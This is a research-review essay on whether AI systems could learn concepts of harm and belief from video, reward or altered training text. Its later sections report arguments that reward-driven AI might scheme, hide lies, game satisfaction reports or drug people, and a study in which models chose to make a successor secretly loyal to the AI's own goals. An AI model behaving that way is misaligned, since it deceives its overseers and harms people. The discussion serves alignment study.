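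Some programs look for harmful events in video without being trained on labels for particular kinds of event. They learn what normal film looks like and flag whatever they predict or reconstruct badly, so they measure how unusual an event is rather than whether it hurts anyone. According to *Human-Centric Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos Using YOLO-World and Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning* (2025), such programs tend to raise false alarms about harmless activities they haven't seen before. A street parade could set one off. They could also miss harm that is common in the training film, such as punches in a boxing gym.

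### Damage to a thing and harm to a being

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model trained without text distinguishes damage to an object from harm to a being.

Researchers could fairly easily use staged or animated clips to test whether V-JEPA's features capture harm to a being or only hard impacts. They could fit a linear probe to those features that tells painful falls from safe landings, using only clips of people, and then apply it unchanged to clips of a hand touching a hot stove and a sack of flour bursting on the floor. The probe should respond to the burn and not the sack if it has picked up harm to a being, and the reverse if it has picked up hard impacts.

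Even models trained on text may fail to apply such distinctions to pictures. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models strongly preferred saving humans to saving animals when they read about a dilemma or received a caption of it, but the preference almost disappeared when they saw the dilemma as an image. They had evidently learned the preference, but may simply have failed to work out who was in the picture.

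### Does a learner need pain or reward of its own?

One could argue that no amount of film would teach a model about harm, because nothing in the film is good or bad for the model. V-JEPA's training penalises only wrong predictions, so a clip of a child falling and crying is no worse for the model than one of the same child laughing, if it predicts both equally well. An infant, by contrast, can learn from its own pain and comfort. People's own pain also seems to be involved when they watch others in pain. In an experiment described in *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, volunteers who watched an actor receive painful heat found heat on their own skin more intense and more unpleasant. The effect was stronger if they felt positively about the actor.

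Other people's distress, however, is visible and follows patterns. According to *Emotional mimicry signals pain empathy as evidenced by facial electromyography*, people in pain typically lower their brows, tighten their eyelids, wrinkle their noses and raise their upper lips. A burn and a fall look different, but this grimace can follow either, and people then tend to pull away and avoid the cause in future. A model could better predict what comes next in film if it represented what such events have in common. That would also give it a way to tell the child from the sack of flour, since only the child winces.

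People born unable to feel pain provide some support for this reply. *Walking a fine line* describes a brain-imaging study in which seeing others in pain activated two of the same brain regions in these people as in everyone else. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that pictures of bodily damage distress them. But they have presumably known fear and disappointment, and have heard others talk about pain all their lives. Their case therefore shows that a learner can learn about harm without feeling pain, but not that it can do so without any signal of good and bad.

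The reply is more convincing about how a model could pick out harmful events than about how it could class them as bad. A model could predict every grimace and still treat it as just another effect, like a puddle after rain. To class the cause of a grimace as bad, it would have to assume that people avoid what is bad for them, and a perverse agent violates that assumption. Even a model that felt pain and found falling bad for itself would have to assume that falling is bad for others.

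Visible distress is also an imperfect guide to harm. A child may scream during a vaccination that leaves them better off, and someone whose savings have been stolen may show no distress until they find out. A model that judged harm by visible distress would count the vaccination as harm and miss the theft. It might correct the first mistake by watching enough unvaccinated children fall ill, but it couldn't correct the second without understanding that the money belonged to someone.

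## Comparisons of models trained on different sources

If a model trained on film and a model trained on text learned the same concept of harm, text would be a faster way to learn something that can also be learned by watching. If only the text model had the concept, human writing would probably be its source. Researchers have so far made more general comparisons. They have found that models trained on pictures, video and text are similar in which broad kinds of things they represent as alike, but much less similar in the details. Researchers can also compare programs that learn from reward instead of from people, which raises the question of whether a model that has a concept will act on it.

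### Two reasons to expect agreement

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same events, and a good enough learner should be able to infer the events from either.

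Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world made up of separate events. In contrastive learning, a common kind of training, a model learns to tell things that occur close together from things that don't. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose 1 per cent of moments contain a fall, 2 per cent contain crying and 0.5 per cent contain both. Falls and crying then occur together 0.005 / (0.01 × 0.02) = 25 times as often as they would by chance, so the model treats them as closely related. If every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, this ratio is 25 in both the pictures and the sentences, and models trained on either learn the same similarities. Something like this seems to happen with colours. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each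 other in photographs, and got roughly the arrangement that language models learn from text. This arrangement also resembles human colour perception.

Most text doesn't meet that condition. People write about the afternoon when a child fell off a wall, but not about the hundreds of afternoons when nobody did. Huh and colleagues also accept that some information exists in only one medium. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture might not convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their sources share information. Their second example is a value, so the hypothesis is weakest for the kind of concept that matters here.

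Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, makes a similar prediction about individual concepts. Most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. To predict how a gear will affect the rest of a machine, one needs its angle of rotation but not the positions of its atoms. In symbols, f(X) is a sufficient summary of X if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

for any distant Y. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most high-level human concepts are compact summaries of this kind, so very different learners should discover them too.

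In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader objected that the hypothesis is more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", because human ideas of justice depend partly on social instincts that evolution produced by a long and accidental route. But the same reader added, and Wentworth agreed, that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. For example, it would be hard to predict who goes to prison without some idea of what people count as a crime. A learner might therefore need a concept of what people call wrong, even if it would not have formed that concept on its own.

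Commenting on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth put the chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85 per cent or more. He was less sure about human values themselves, because they can differ widely between cultures. By that reasoning, a model trained without human text is more likely to learn the concept of injury than the concept of moral wrong.

### How far pictures and text agree

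Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model places closest to it. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. With N for a set of neighbours, k = 10 and n = 1,024, the score is

(1/n) Σ |N(picture i) ∩ N(caption i)| / k

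Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. At that score, an average of 1.6 neighbours in ten matched, compared with about 0.1 in ten for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the agreement between vision models and language models doesn't hold up in larger collections. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, so two models can agree because there is no better match. With millions of pictures, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision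 models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the test was not too strict for models to agree. Agreement between pictures and text held steady only when the number of closest matches compared grew along with the collection, which makes the test much coarser.

They also compared the full pattern of distances between photographs in a set sorted into categories. Agreement between language and vision models was 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement among vision models. Longer captions raised it, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap. The figure was higher, at 77 to 85 per cent, for distances between pictures in the same category, which is surprising if the two kinds of model differ mainly in fine detail.

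Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that bigger networks can get higher agreement scores even when the captions are shuffled so that they no longer match the pictures. After they corrected for this, the trend towards agreement largely vanished for measures of overall geometry but survived for nearest neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that overall structure also converges if it is measured only by which items are linked. They joined all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, and found that the models increasingly share the same links, although the lengths of those links still differ.

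Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer agree better with vision models as they get better at reasoning tasks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the original trend returns with detailed captions written by people. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a test of general knowledge and at 0.73 with scores on science questions, but not reliably with scores in arithmetic. When a program cut the captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation with general knowledge was still 0.59. The best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3 for agreement, against about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These tests again used 1,024 captioned examples, so they don't resolve the objection about larger collections.

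Telling harm from help can depend on small details. A photograph of a girl pushing a boy off a wall may show the same children, the same wall and nearly the same pose as one of her grabbing him as he slips. Two models that both group playground scenes together could still differ considerably in how they distinguish the push from the grab. An average agreement score wouldn't reveal this, since agreement varies from one item to the next. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that researchers can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models by choosing the pictures.

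Even strong agreement between models trained on pictures and models trained on text would not prove that a model could learn without data from people, because people tend to photograph the same things they write about. Koepke and colleagues expect broad agreement because pictures and text on the internet overlap so much.

### Video and text

A film can show whether the girl reached out before or after the boy slipped, which a photograph can't. *Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure to compare video and text in 121 vision and language models, on 1,024 YouTube clips that ten people had each described in a sentence. With one description and one frame per clip, the best score was about 0.21. Averaging an image model's output over eight frames raised it to 0.22, and VideoMAEv2, a video model trained without text, did better still. With more frames and all ten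 descriptions, the score came close to 0.4. Using ten descriptions instead of one raised the score by 60 per cent on average, with no change to the models. A low score can therefore reflect how little information a single caption gives a language model.

VideoMAEv2 hardly beat untrained networks in Garrido and colleagues' tests of physical events. A video model that hasn't learned that a ball hidden behind a screen still exists can evidently sort clips much as a language model sorts their descriptions. To do this, it may only need to recognise that one clip shows cooking and another shows swimming.

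Zhu and colleagues also tested sensitivity to the order of events, using 180 synthetic clips in which one coloured circle appears before or after another. The language models tended to place "A red circle appears after a blue circle" closest to the same sentence with the colours swapped, which describes the opposite order. In a second test, on real videos, they replaced the captions with versions that reordered the events, and the agreement fell only slightly. Both tests concern the models' internal similarities, and a language model may well answer correctly when asked which circle came first. But the agreement score is a poor guide to whether two models agree about who did what to whom, and in what order.

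As with pictures, Koepke and colleagues found that agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell as the video collection grew, up to 100,000 clips. You and colleagues likewise found that video and text models agree more on which clips belong together than on how far apart they are. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this kind of agreement as largely unexplored for models that predict the results of actions.

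None of these studies gives a separate score for social or moral content. Garcia and colleagues found that captions predicted people's judgements of social scenes better than video models did, which gives reason to expect a lower score. A direct test would use pairs of clips that match except that the same person helps in one and hinders in the other. Researchers could then check whether a video model trained without text separates helping clips from hindering clips as clearly as a language model separates their descriptions.

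### What text conveys about a concept

One can also compare text-trained models with people, who have bodies as well as language. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate 4,442 words, using the same questions that people had answered in two large surveys. For each model and question, they checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

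| Kind of question | Example for "flower" | Cases where the model did no worse than a person |
|---|---|---|
| Not about the senses | How exciting or calming is it? | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | How much do you experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

The size of the drop from one row to the next varies by model. When Xu and colleagues compared whole patterns of similarity between words, the two OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the first kind of question, but much worse on movement. The two Google models did much worse on the senses than on the first kind of question, but no worse on movement than on the senses.

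GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that such models came closer to people on questions about vision, touch and how easily a word calls up a mental image. They suggest that what a model learns from pictures can carry over to other senses. But the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pictures. GPT-4 had all six successes in the last two rows of the table, while Gemini, which had also learned from pictures, had none.

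The first row is the most relevant to harm because it includes how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. GPT-4 did no worse than a person on any of the seven questions of this kind. People write a great deal about what they enjoy and dread, and much less about which muscles they use to pick a flower. A model trained on text can therefore learn that people find burns terrible, even if it is inaccurate about how people pull a hand away.

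Rating a word on a given scale is easier than producing the relevant features unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that each brought to mind. They sorted the answers into sensation and movement, emotion and inner states, social content, and word association, then measured whether the models used each category for the same words as people did. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

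In that experiment, people answered in German about German nouns, while the models got English translations. That may explain some of the gap, but it can't be the main reason, because a second experiment with 236 other abstract words gave a similar result, 0.33 for the best models against 0.91 for people.

The same models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, morality and social content. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. So the models have most of this information but don't mention it when people would. A model might rate "eviction" as highly emotional when asked, yet mention only landlords and contracts when describing one.

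### Chess without human games

Chess programs come closer to showing what a learner would discover without human data, which comparisons between pictures and text can't show. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns without seeing any human games. It starts with the rules of chess and a network with random weights, then plays millions of games against itself. It looks ahead from each position and adjusts the network to predict the moves that this search favours and the game's final result.

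In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the network had learned ideas that human players use. Most of their labels came from the hand-written rules of an older chess program, Stockfish, which calculate quantities such as material balance, king safety and piece mobility. The probes could read many of these ideas from the trained network. The ideas became readable mainly in the first few tens of thousands of a million training steps. The relative values of the pieces also settled close to those in beginners' books, where a rook is worth five pawns and a queen nine.

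AlphaZero's knowledge of chess developed differently from people's. It began by trying a wide range of opening moves and then narrowed them down, whereas the range in recorded human games started narrow and widened over the centuries. However, the probes of its network could only find ideas that people had already named.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had found without human examples and that human experts lacked. They searched its internal activity for directions that separate the lines of play it chose from worse ones. They kept only directions that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples, and that described AlphaZero's games better than they described human games. They then turned these into puzzles for four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on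 new puzzles built around the same ideas. The sample was small, and practice with an unfamiliar style of puzzle may have helped. But the study is good evidence that a system trained without human examples can find ideas that experts lack but are able to learn.

Human ideas are easier to rediscover in a game with a fixed goal. AlphaZero and human players have the same objective, so an idea that helps one to win will usually help the other. The rules determine who has won, the whole position is always visible, and AlphaZero can try a bad move millions of times without lasting consequences. It can learn from its own games that losing a queen is bad, because it loses more often without one. But people specified that losing the game is bad, and everything AlphaZero learned about good and bad moves depends on that small piece of human input.

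Unlike a game, harm has no built-in score. If engineers supplied a score that penalized injuries, a system trained on it might well discover what causes them, including dangers that people have overlooked. But the judgment that injuries count against an action would have come from the engineers.

### Having a concept and being moved by it

A program trained to lose at chess would also need to detect when its king was safe, so it could avoid those positions. It could have the same concept of king safety as AlphaZero and use it for the opposite purpose. Similarly, a bully may be as good as a nurse at telling what hurts, but use that knowledge to cause pain.

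Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in February 2026 that language models get their decent behaviour, as well as their knowledge, from imitation. He thinks only two ways of choosing actions are likely to lead to very capable AI. One is to search for whatever actions bring about a desired result, as programs trained by reward do. The other is to predict what a skilled person would do, and then do it. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all of their abilities the second way, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

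A system that searches for whatever actions get results has no such restraint built in. Byrnes argues that this kind of search turns "it is bad to lie" into "it is bad to get caught lying", and that a system rewarded for making people happy might drug them. He adds that imitation alone won't produce AI that can keep inventing new sciences for centuries without human help. Such AI would have to keep changing itself according to some standard of success, which would eventually dilute what it had learned from people. He therefore expects superhuman AI to be ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

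Critics point out that people pursue results too, and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to evolved social instincts and says that nobody yet knows how to build their equivalent into a machine. One reply is that the details of those instincts may not matter. Humans evolved under pressure to look like good allies, and the easiest way to look like one may be to become one, because it is hard to keep up a pretence for years among people who know you well. Developers could put AI under stronger pressure of the same kind, since they can record everything it does, stage situations to test it and examine its internal activity. Byrnes answers that a clever enough schemer would copy whatever behaviour earns the reward, so the training would at best favour neither the schemer nor the honest system.

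The schemer and the honest system behave identically whenever someone can check, so developers face the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. But developers can also examine the system's internal activity, which gives them evidence the observer didn't have. How much they can learn from that evidence is probably the most important question in this part of the dispute.

Other critics doubt that reward would erase what a model has learned from people. A model that starts with a decent character might choose projects in line with that character and notice when success at a project conflicts with the values behind it, as many good scientists and entrepreneurs do. A reward for passing or failing a test also conveys at most one bit of information, far less than the model has already absorbed from text. Byrnes replies that such a character may last for a while, but not through unlimited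 learning with no human input. Critics also note that developers are already using more and more reward to train language models, which makes claims about where the models' abilities come from less certain. How the models behave as reward's share of training grows should provide some evidence about who is right.

Another objection is that humans are not very good examples to imitate, since many people throughout history have treated others cruelly when it was convenient. Byrnes distinguishes this from ruthlessness, because someone who is cruel to enemies may still love their friends. But human text describes tyrants as well as nurses, so imitation alone doesn't determine which of them a model will resemble.

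### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that a system that learns from human data can't get far beyond what people already know. They want AI agents to learn from long streams of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable results. Under current methods, a person may judge a cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton would base the reward on whether someone who ate the cake liked it.

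People would still give testimony, but they would report how a cake tasted or whether a treatment hurt instead of passing on conclusions such as "pushing is wrong". A system that learned about harm from many such reports would depend on people for facts about how they fared, but could work out for itself which actions cause harm.

Silver and Sutton also propose that people help set the reward. If a user asked to get fitter, for example, a network might combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. It would revise the combination if the user was unhappy with the results. They think this could correct a badly chosen goal before it did serious damage. Byrnes considers the problem unsolved, because a system that maximises a person's reported satisfaction can also be rewarded for manipulating the reports.

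Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained to imitate human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. Experience could correct that explanation, because predictions about a falling stone can be tested, and it could also correct a mistaken belief about which treatments hurt. But if the agent had learned from the same people that owning slaves is acceptable, it is much harder to say which of its predictions would fail.

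## Language models whose training text was changed

Silver and Sutton imagined an agent with 5,000-year-old ideas, and engineers have built language models whose training text stops about a century ago. If a model inherits its values from human text, changing the text should change the values. Researchers have tested this by changing the period of the text and what it says about AI, and by questioning the same models in several languages. The models' judgments on contested subjects do seem to change with the text. Whether basic ideas such as harm or mistaken belief would change too is less clear, because nobody seems to have trained a model on text without the words for them.

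### Models that stop before 1931

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest they know of, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The modern model did better on knowledge questions, but its lead roughly halved when they left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

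Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English, nearly all from books. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three much smaller models on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918.

Some text from after the cutoff date always gets into the training data, through wrong dates or modern introductions to old books. Talkie has learned about Roosevelt's New Deal and a little about the Second World War. Kocur puts the share of later text in the Polish collection at no more than 0.38 per cent, as far as the checks could find. The largest Polish model seems to lack information about the later twentieth century. When prompted about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it dated it to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

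The Polish models also reproduce the prejudices of their period. Given the words "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model produced a stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest wrote something like a population report, with invented numbers that contradicted each other.

That prompt encourages hostility, so Kocur also gave the largest model 2,577 neutral openings. The model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of its continuations. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. At that rate, about 1 per cent of all the continuations would be prejudiced, but a sample of 32 makes this estimate very uncertain. The count also doesn't show how often a modern model would produce prejudiced text.

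The tavern-keeper is still good evidence of inheritance, because the model has never observed a tavern and can only have got this character from what people wrote. A learner that watched real tavern-keepers would be very unlikely to form the same view of them.

### Twelve moral questions for talkie

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI. They turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. Each model had to say whether this was good or bad, and why. The other items concerned:

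- contraception, abortion and euthanasia,
- the death penalty, the physical punishment of children and police permits for guns,
- interracial marriage, sex before marriage and same-sex relations, and
- women in high political office and openly gay teachers.

The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve.

The researchers then assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to one of the two models. After a short conversation with the model, each person predicted its verdict and reason on four of the items. A prediction scored 5 if it gave the right side for essentially the right reason, 3 for the right side with a different reason, and 1 for the wrong side. People averaged 4.27 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

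People could therefore predict a model from 1930 almost as well as a modern one. But they had three attempts at each item, with feedback after each, and only the best attempt counted, so someone who chose the wrong side could switch. The scores don't show how well people knew the attitudes of 1930 beforehand.

They also don't show that talkie represents those attitudes. Yakura and colleagues could compare talkie's answers with early Gallup polls on eight of the items, and five matched. Coin flips would match at least five about a third of the time. The polls were taken after 1930, so opinion may have changed by then. Most people in 1930 never published anything, so published text may not reflect their views.

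Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, make the related point that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. People of the same period also disagreed with each other. One question in the paper is how much the British politician Macaulay contributed to bringing Western education to India. A British commission in 1882 gave most of the credit to Macaulay, while an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 gave it to Indians.

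Their benchmark provides a fair comparison between talkie and its twin, since the two differ only in their training text. It takes its questions from texts published between 1831 and 1930. When filling a gap in a passage, talkie chose the authentic answer 39.5 per cent of the time and the twin 18.2 per cent. But the benchmark ranges from arithmetic to verse and doesn't measure moral verdicts separately.

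### Which verdicts shift with the period

Yakura and colleagues set out to find contested subjects, and they picked some of the twelve questions because public opinion on them had moved a long way. They warn that the twelve are not a neutral sample, so ten disagreements out of twelve don't show that almost all of morality changed in a century. None of the questions is about stealing from a friend or pushing a child off a wall.

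Talkie's reasons suggest that some moral concerns stayed the same. Its output justified the death penalty by describing murder as "a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished", and justified hitting a child who misbehaves as a way to prevent worse behaviour. Many people today would reject both verdicts but agree that murder is dreadful and that it matters how children turn out.

Talkie's answer on interracial marriage was that such marriages are unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This is partly a factual claim, which someone could test by observing couples, provided they accounted for the effects of neighbours' hostility. Some of what talkie inherited therefore consists of factual claims that observation could correct. Participants who questioned talkie also pointed out that its answers supported equality in general but not for particular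 groups. The principles in these examples are familiar, but the answers differ in whom the principles cover or in what facts they assume.

These are only a few examples. A better test would give talkie and its twin a list that mixes contested acts with acts that nearly everyone condemns. The published talkie models include the twin, so researchers could run this test now. GPT-5.5 is a poorer comparison than the twin because it differs from talkie in size, design and later training as well as in training text. It also gave no position in 94 of 300 trial answers, so Yakura and colleagues made it choose one.

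The results of such a test would be easier to interpret where the models' verdicts differed, because a verdict that changes with the text probably came from the text. If both models gave the same verdict, it might be one that any learner would reach, or both might have copied it from their training text. For example, writers condemned murder in 1930 and still do, so both models could have copied that verdict.

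### Modern models as teachers of old ones

A newly trained model only continues text, so developers fine-tune it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on questions and answers built from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used two modern models, having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers and training talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from modern AI inevitably makes talkie less true to its period. After this process, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern website.

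Modern moral attitudes could enter the model in the same way. If the judge gives slightly lower marks to a bigoted answer, each round of training moves the model's attitudes a little closer to present-day ones. It is unclear how far this affects the twelve verdicts, because Yakura and colleagues describe their version of talkie as fine-tuned in one place and as not fine-tuned in another. But contamination would tend to make talkie agree with GPT-5.5, so it might explain the two agreements but can't easily explain the ten disagreements.

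Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM's fine-tuning examples, in which every answer uses only words from a passage written before 1914 and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, people checked them, and a version of the 1913 model wrote most of the rest. Modern models still helped to choose which examples to keep. This added no modern sentences to the answers but did affect which answers the model learned from, much as selecting film affects what a video model learns. Luo and colleagues tested the model's general ability and its knowledge of events, but not its moral verdicts.

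### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed only what the training text says about AI, whereas comparing periods changes everything in the text at once. They trained four models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary text. For another, they removed documents that discuss AI or portray intelligent machines as evil, about 9 per cent of the main collection, and repeated other documents to make up the difference. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI behaves badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

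They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant has two options, and had each model choose as the assistant. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the misaligned option, the one its developers would not want.

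| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The drop from 45 to 9 per cent is less surprising given that each question covered had an average of 2,815 documents about good behaviour. But the rate fell just as steeply on questions the documents did not cover, so the model had not merely memorised answers. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others.

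The differences partly survived later training. All four models went through the same fine-tuning, and the researchers then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can target bad behaviour more easily if earlier training text described it. If so, removing every description of wrongdoing could make a model harder to improve.

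The researchers trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting. The experiment also provides little evidence about where the concept of harm comes from, since all four models learned from plenty of human writing about lying, theft and injury. Changing the training text changed what the models predicted an AI would do, which could happen without any change in what they represent as harmful.

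The model trained without text about AI still chose the aligned option most of the time. It may have applied what people write about decent conduct in general, or the aligned options may have been worded more attractively.

### The same models in six languages

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, changed the language of the questions rather than the training text. If a model has learned what Hindi speakers think from Hindi text and what English speakers think from English text, its answers should vary with the language of the question. They tested 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, using both translated dilemmas and dilemmas that people had judged in their own language.

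On the second kind of dilemma, the models matched the majority judgement best in English, with a score of 0.75 out of 1, and worst in Hindi, with 0.32. These dilemmas had not been translated, so translation can't explain the gap. But the models may understand Hindi less well, in which case the low score needn't reflect different values.

A set of dilemmas from China is more informative. The models matched Chinese judgements slightly better when questioned in Russian than in Chinese. Chinese should have given the best match if the models had learned Chinese moral views mainly from Chinese text.

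The reasons varied less than the verdicts. The researchers analysed only one model's explanations in detail. These most often weighed consequences in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were more common. Another language model classified the explanations, and an expert checked 40 of them.

Farid and colleagues also looked for the sources of the answers by searching the public training data of the model OLMo 2 for sequences of words that appeared in its answers. Only about 3 per cent of the text in the English answers overlapped word for word with the matching passages. The matches were mostly in the reasoning rather than the final verdict, and were about as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The matching documents were usually in the same language as the answer. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model forms general moral ideas from varied sources instead of reproducing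 passages.

They caution that a match doesn't prove that a document caused a verdict. A verdict that matches no document could still come from the training text. For example, a model could learn from ten thousand differently worded sentences that hitting people is wrong, and then say so in words that appear in none of them. The 3 per cent figure therefore shows only that the model was probably not quoting.

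### Belief tests and the amount of text

False-belief tasks raise the same problem of inheritance. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested models on these tasks at successive stages of training, as they learned from more text. The Pythia models, which learned from comparatively little text, performed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also failed, though it learned from much more. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved, and only late in the main stage of training.

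In these stories, one character may be wrong about where an object is, while a second character always knows. When the first character was mistaken, even the largest model leaned towards the old location for the second character as well. Its answers reflected that someone was mistaken, but did not reliably distinguish who.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compared people with 41 models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. Whether a passage used a verb such as "thinks" affected people about as much as it affected many of the models, so people could in principle have learned this effect from patterns in language. But what a character knew affected people more than it affected the models. Patterns in text therefore seem to explain only part of how people reason about beliefs.

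Large language models learn from far more text than any child hears. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts developmental tests, including false-belief tasks, for small models trained on conversations between adults and children and on text for young children. If such a model passed, that would suggest that a modest amount of language is enough to learn the skills tested. Failure would be harder to interpret, because small models can fail even with plenty of text, and children also learn from what they see and from other people.

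### What it would take to remove a concept

The most direct test would be to train a model on text without the words for a concept and see how much of the concept it still grasps. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) suggests a related experiment to find out which kinds of language in the training text help models reason about minds. It mentions "know" and "believe", the kind of verbs that the first Nicaraguan signers used less than later signers did.

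Researchers have carried out removal experiments on other subjects. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes the method for grammar. To test whether a model can work out that "a sketch of lights doesn't appear" is correct and "don't" is not, one removes every sentence whose subject has this structure and trains an identical model on the rest. The measure is

accuracy with the full text − accuracy with the filtered text

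A small difference suggests that the model can infer the rule from other sentences. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) used a similar method on a child-sized amount of text. Its filters removed direct evidence for two rules by deleting only 0.22 per cent of the sentences for one and 0.067 per cent for the other, and the researchers then checked a sample by hand.

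Words for minds and morals are much more common, and verbs such as "think", "know" and "want" turn up in almost any long document, so deleting every document that contains them would leave very little text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a more precise method to remove medical knowledge, filtering out individual tokens. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, and the method did less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents.

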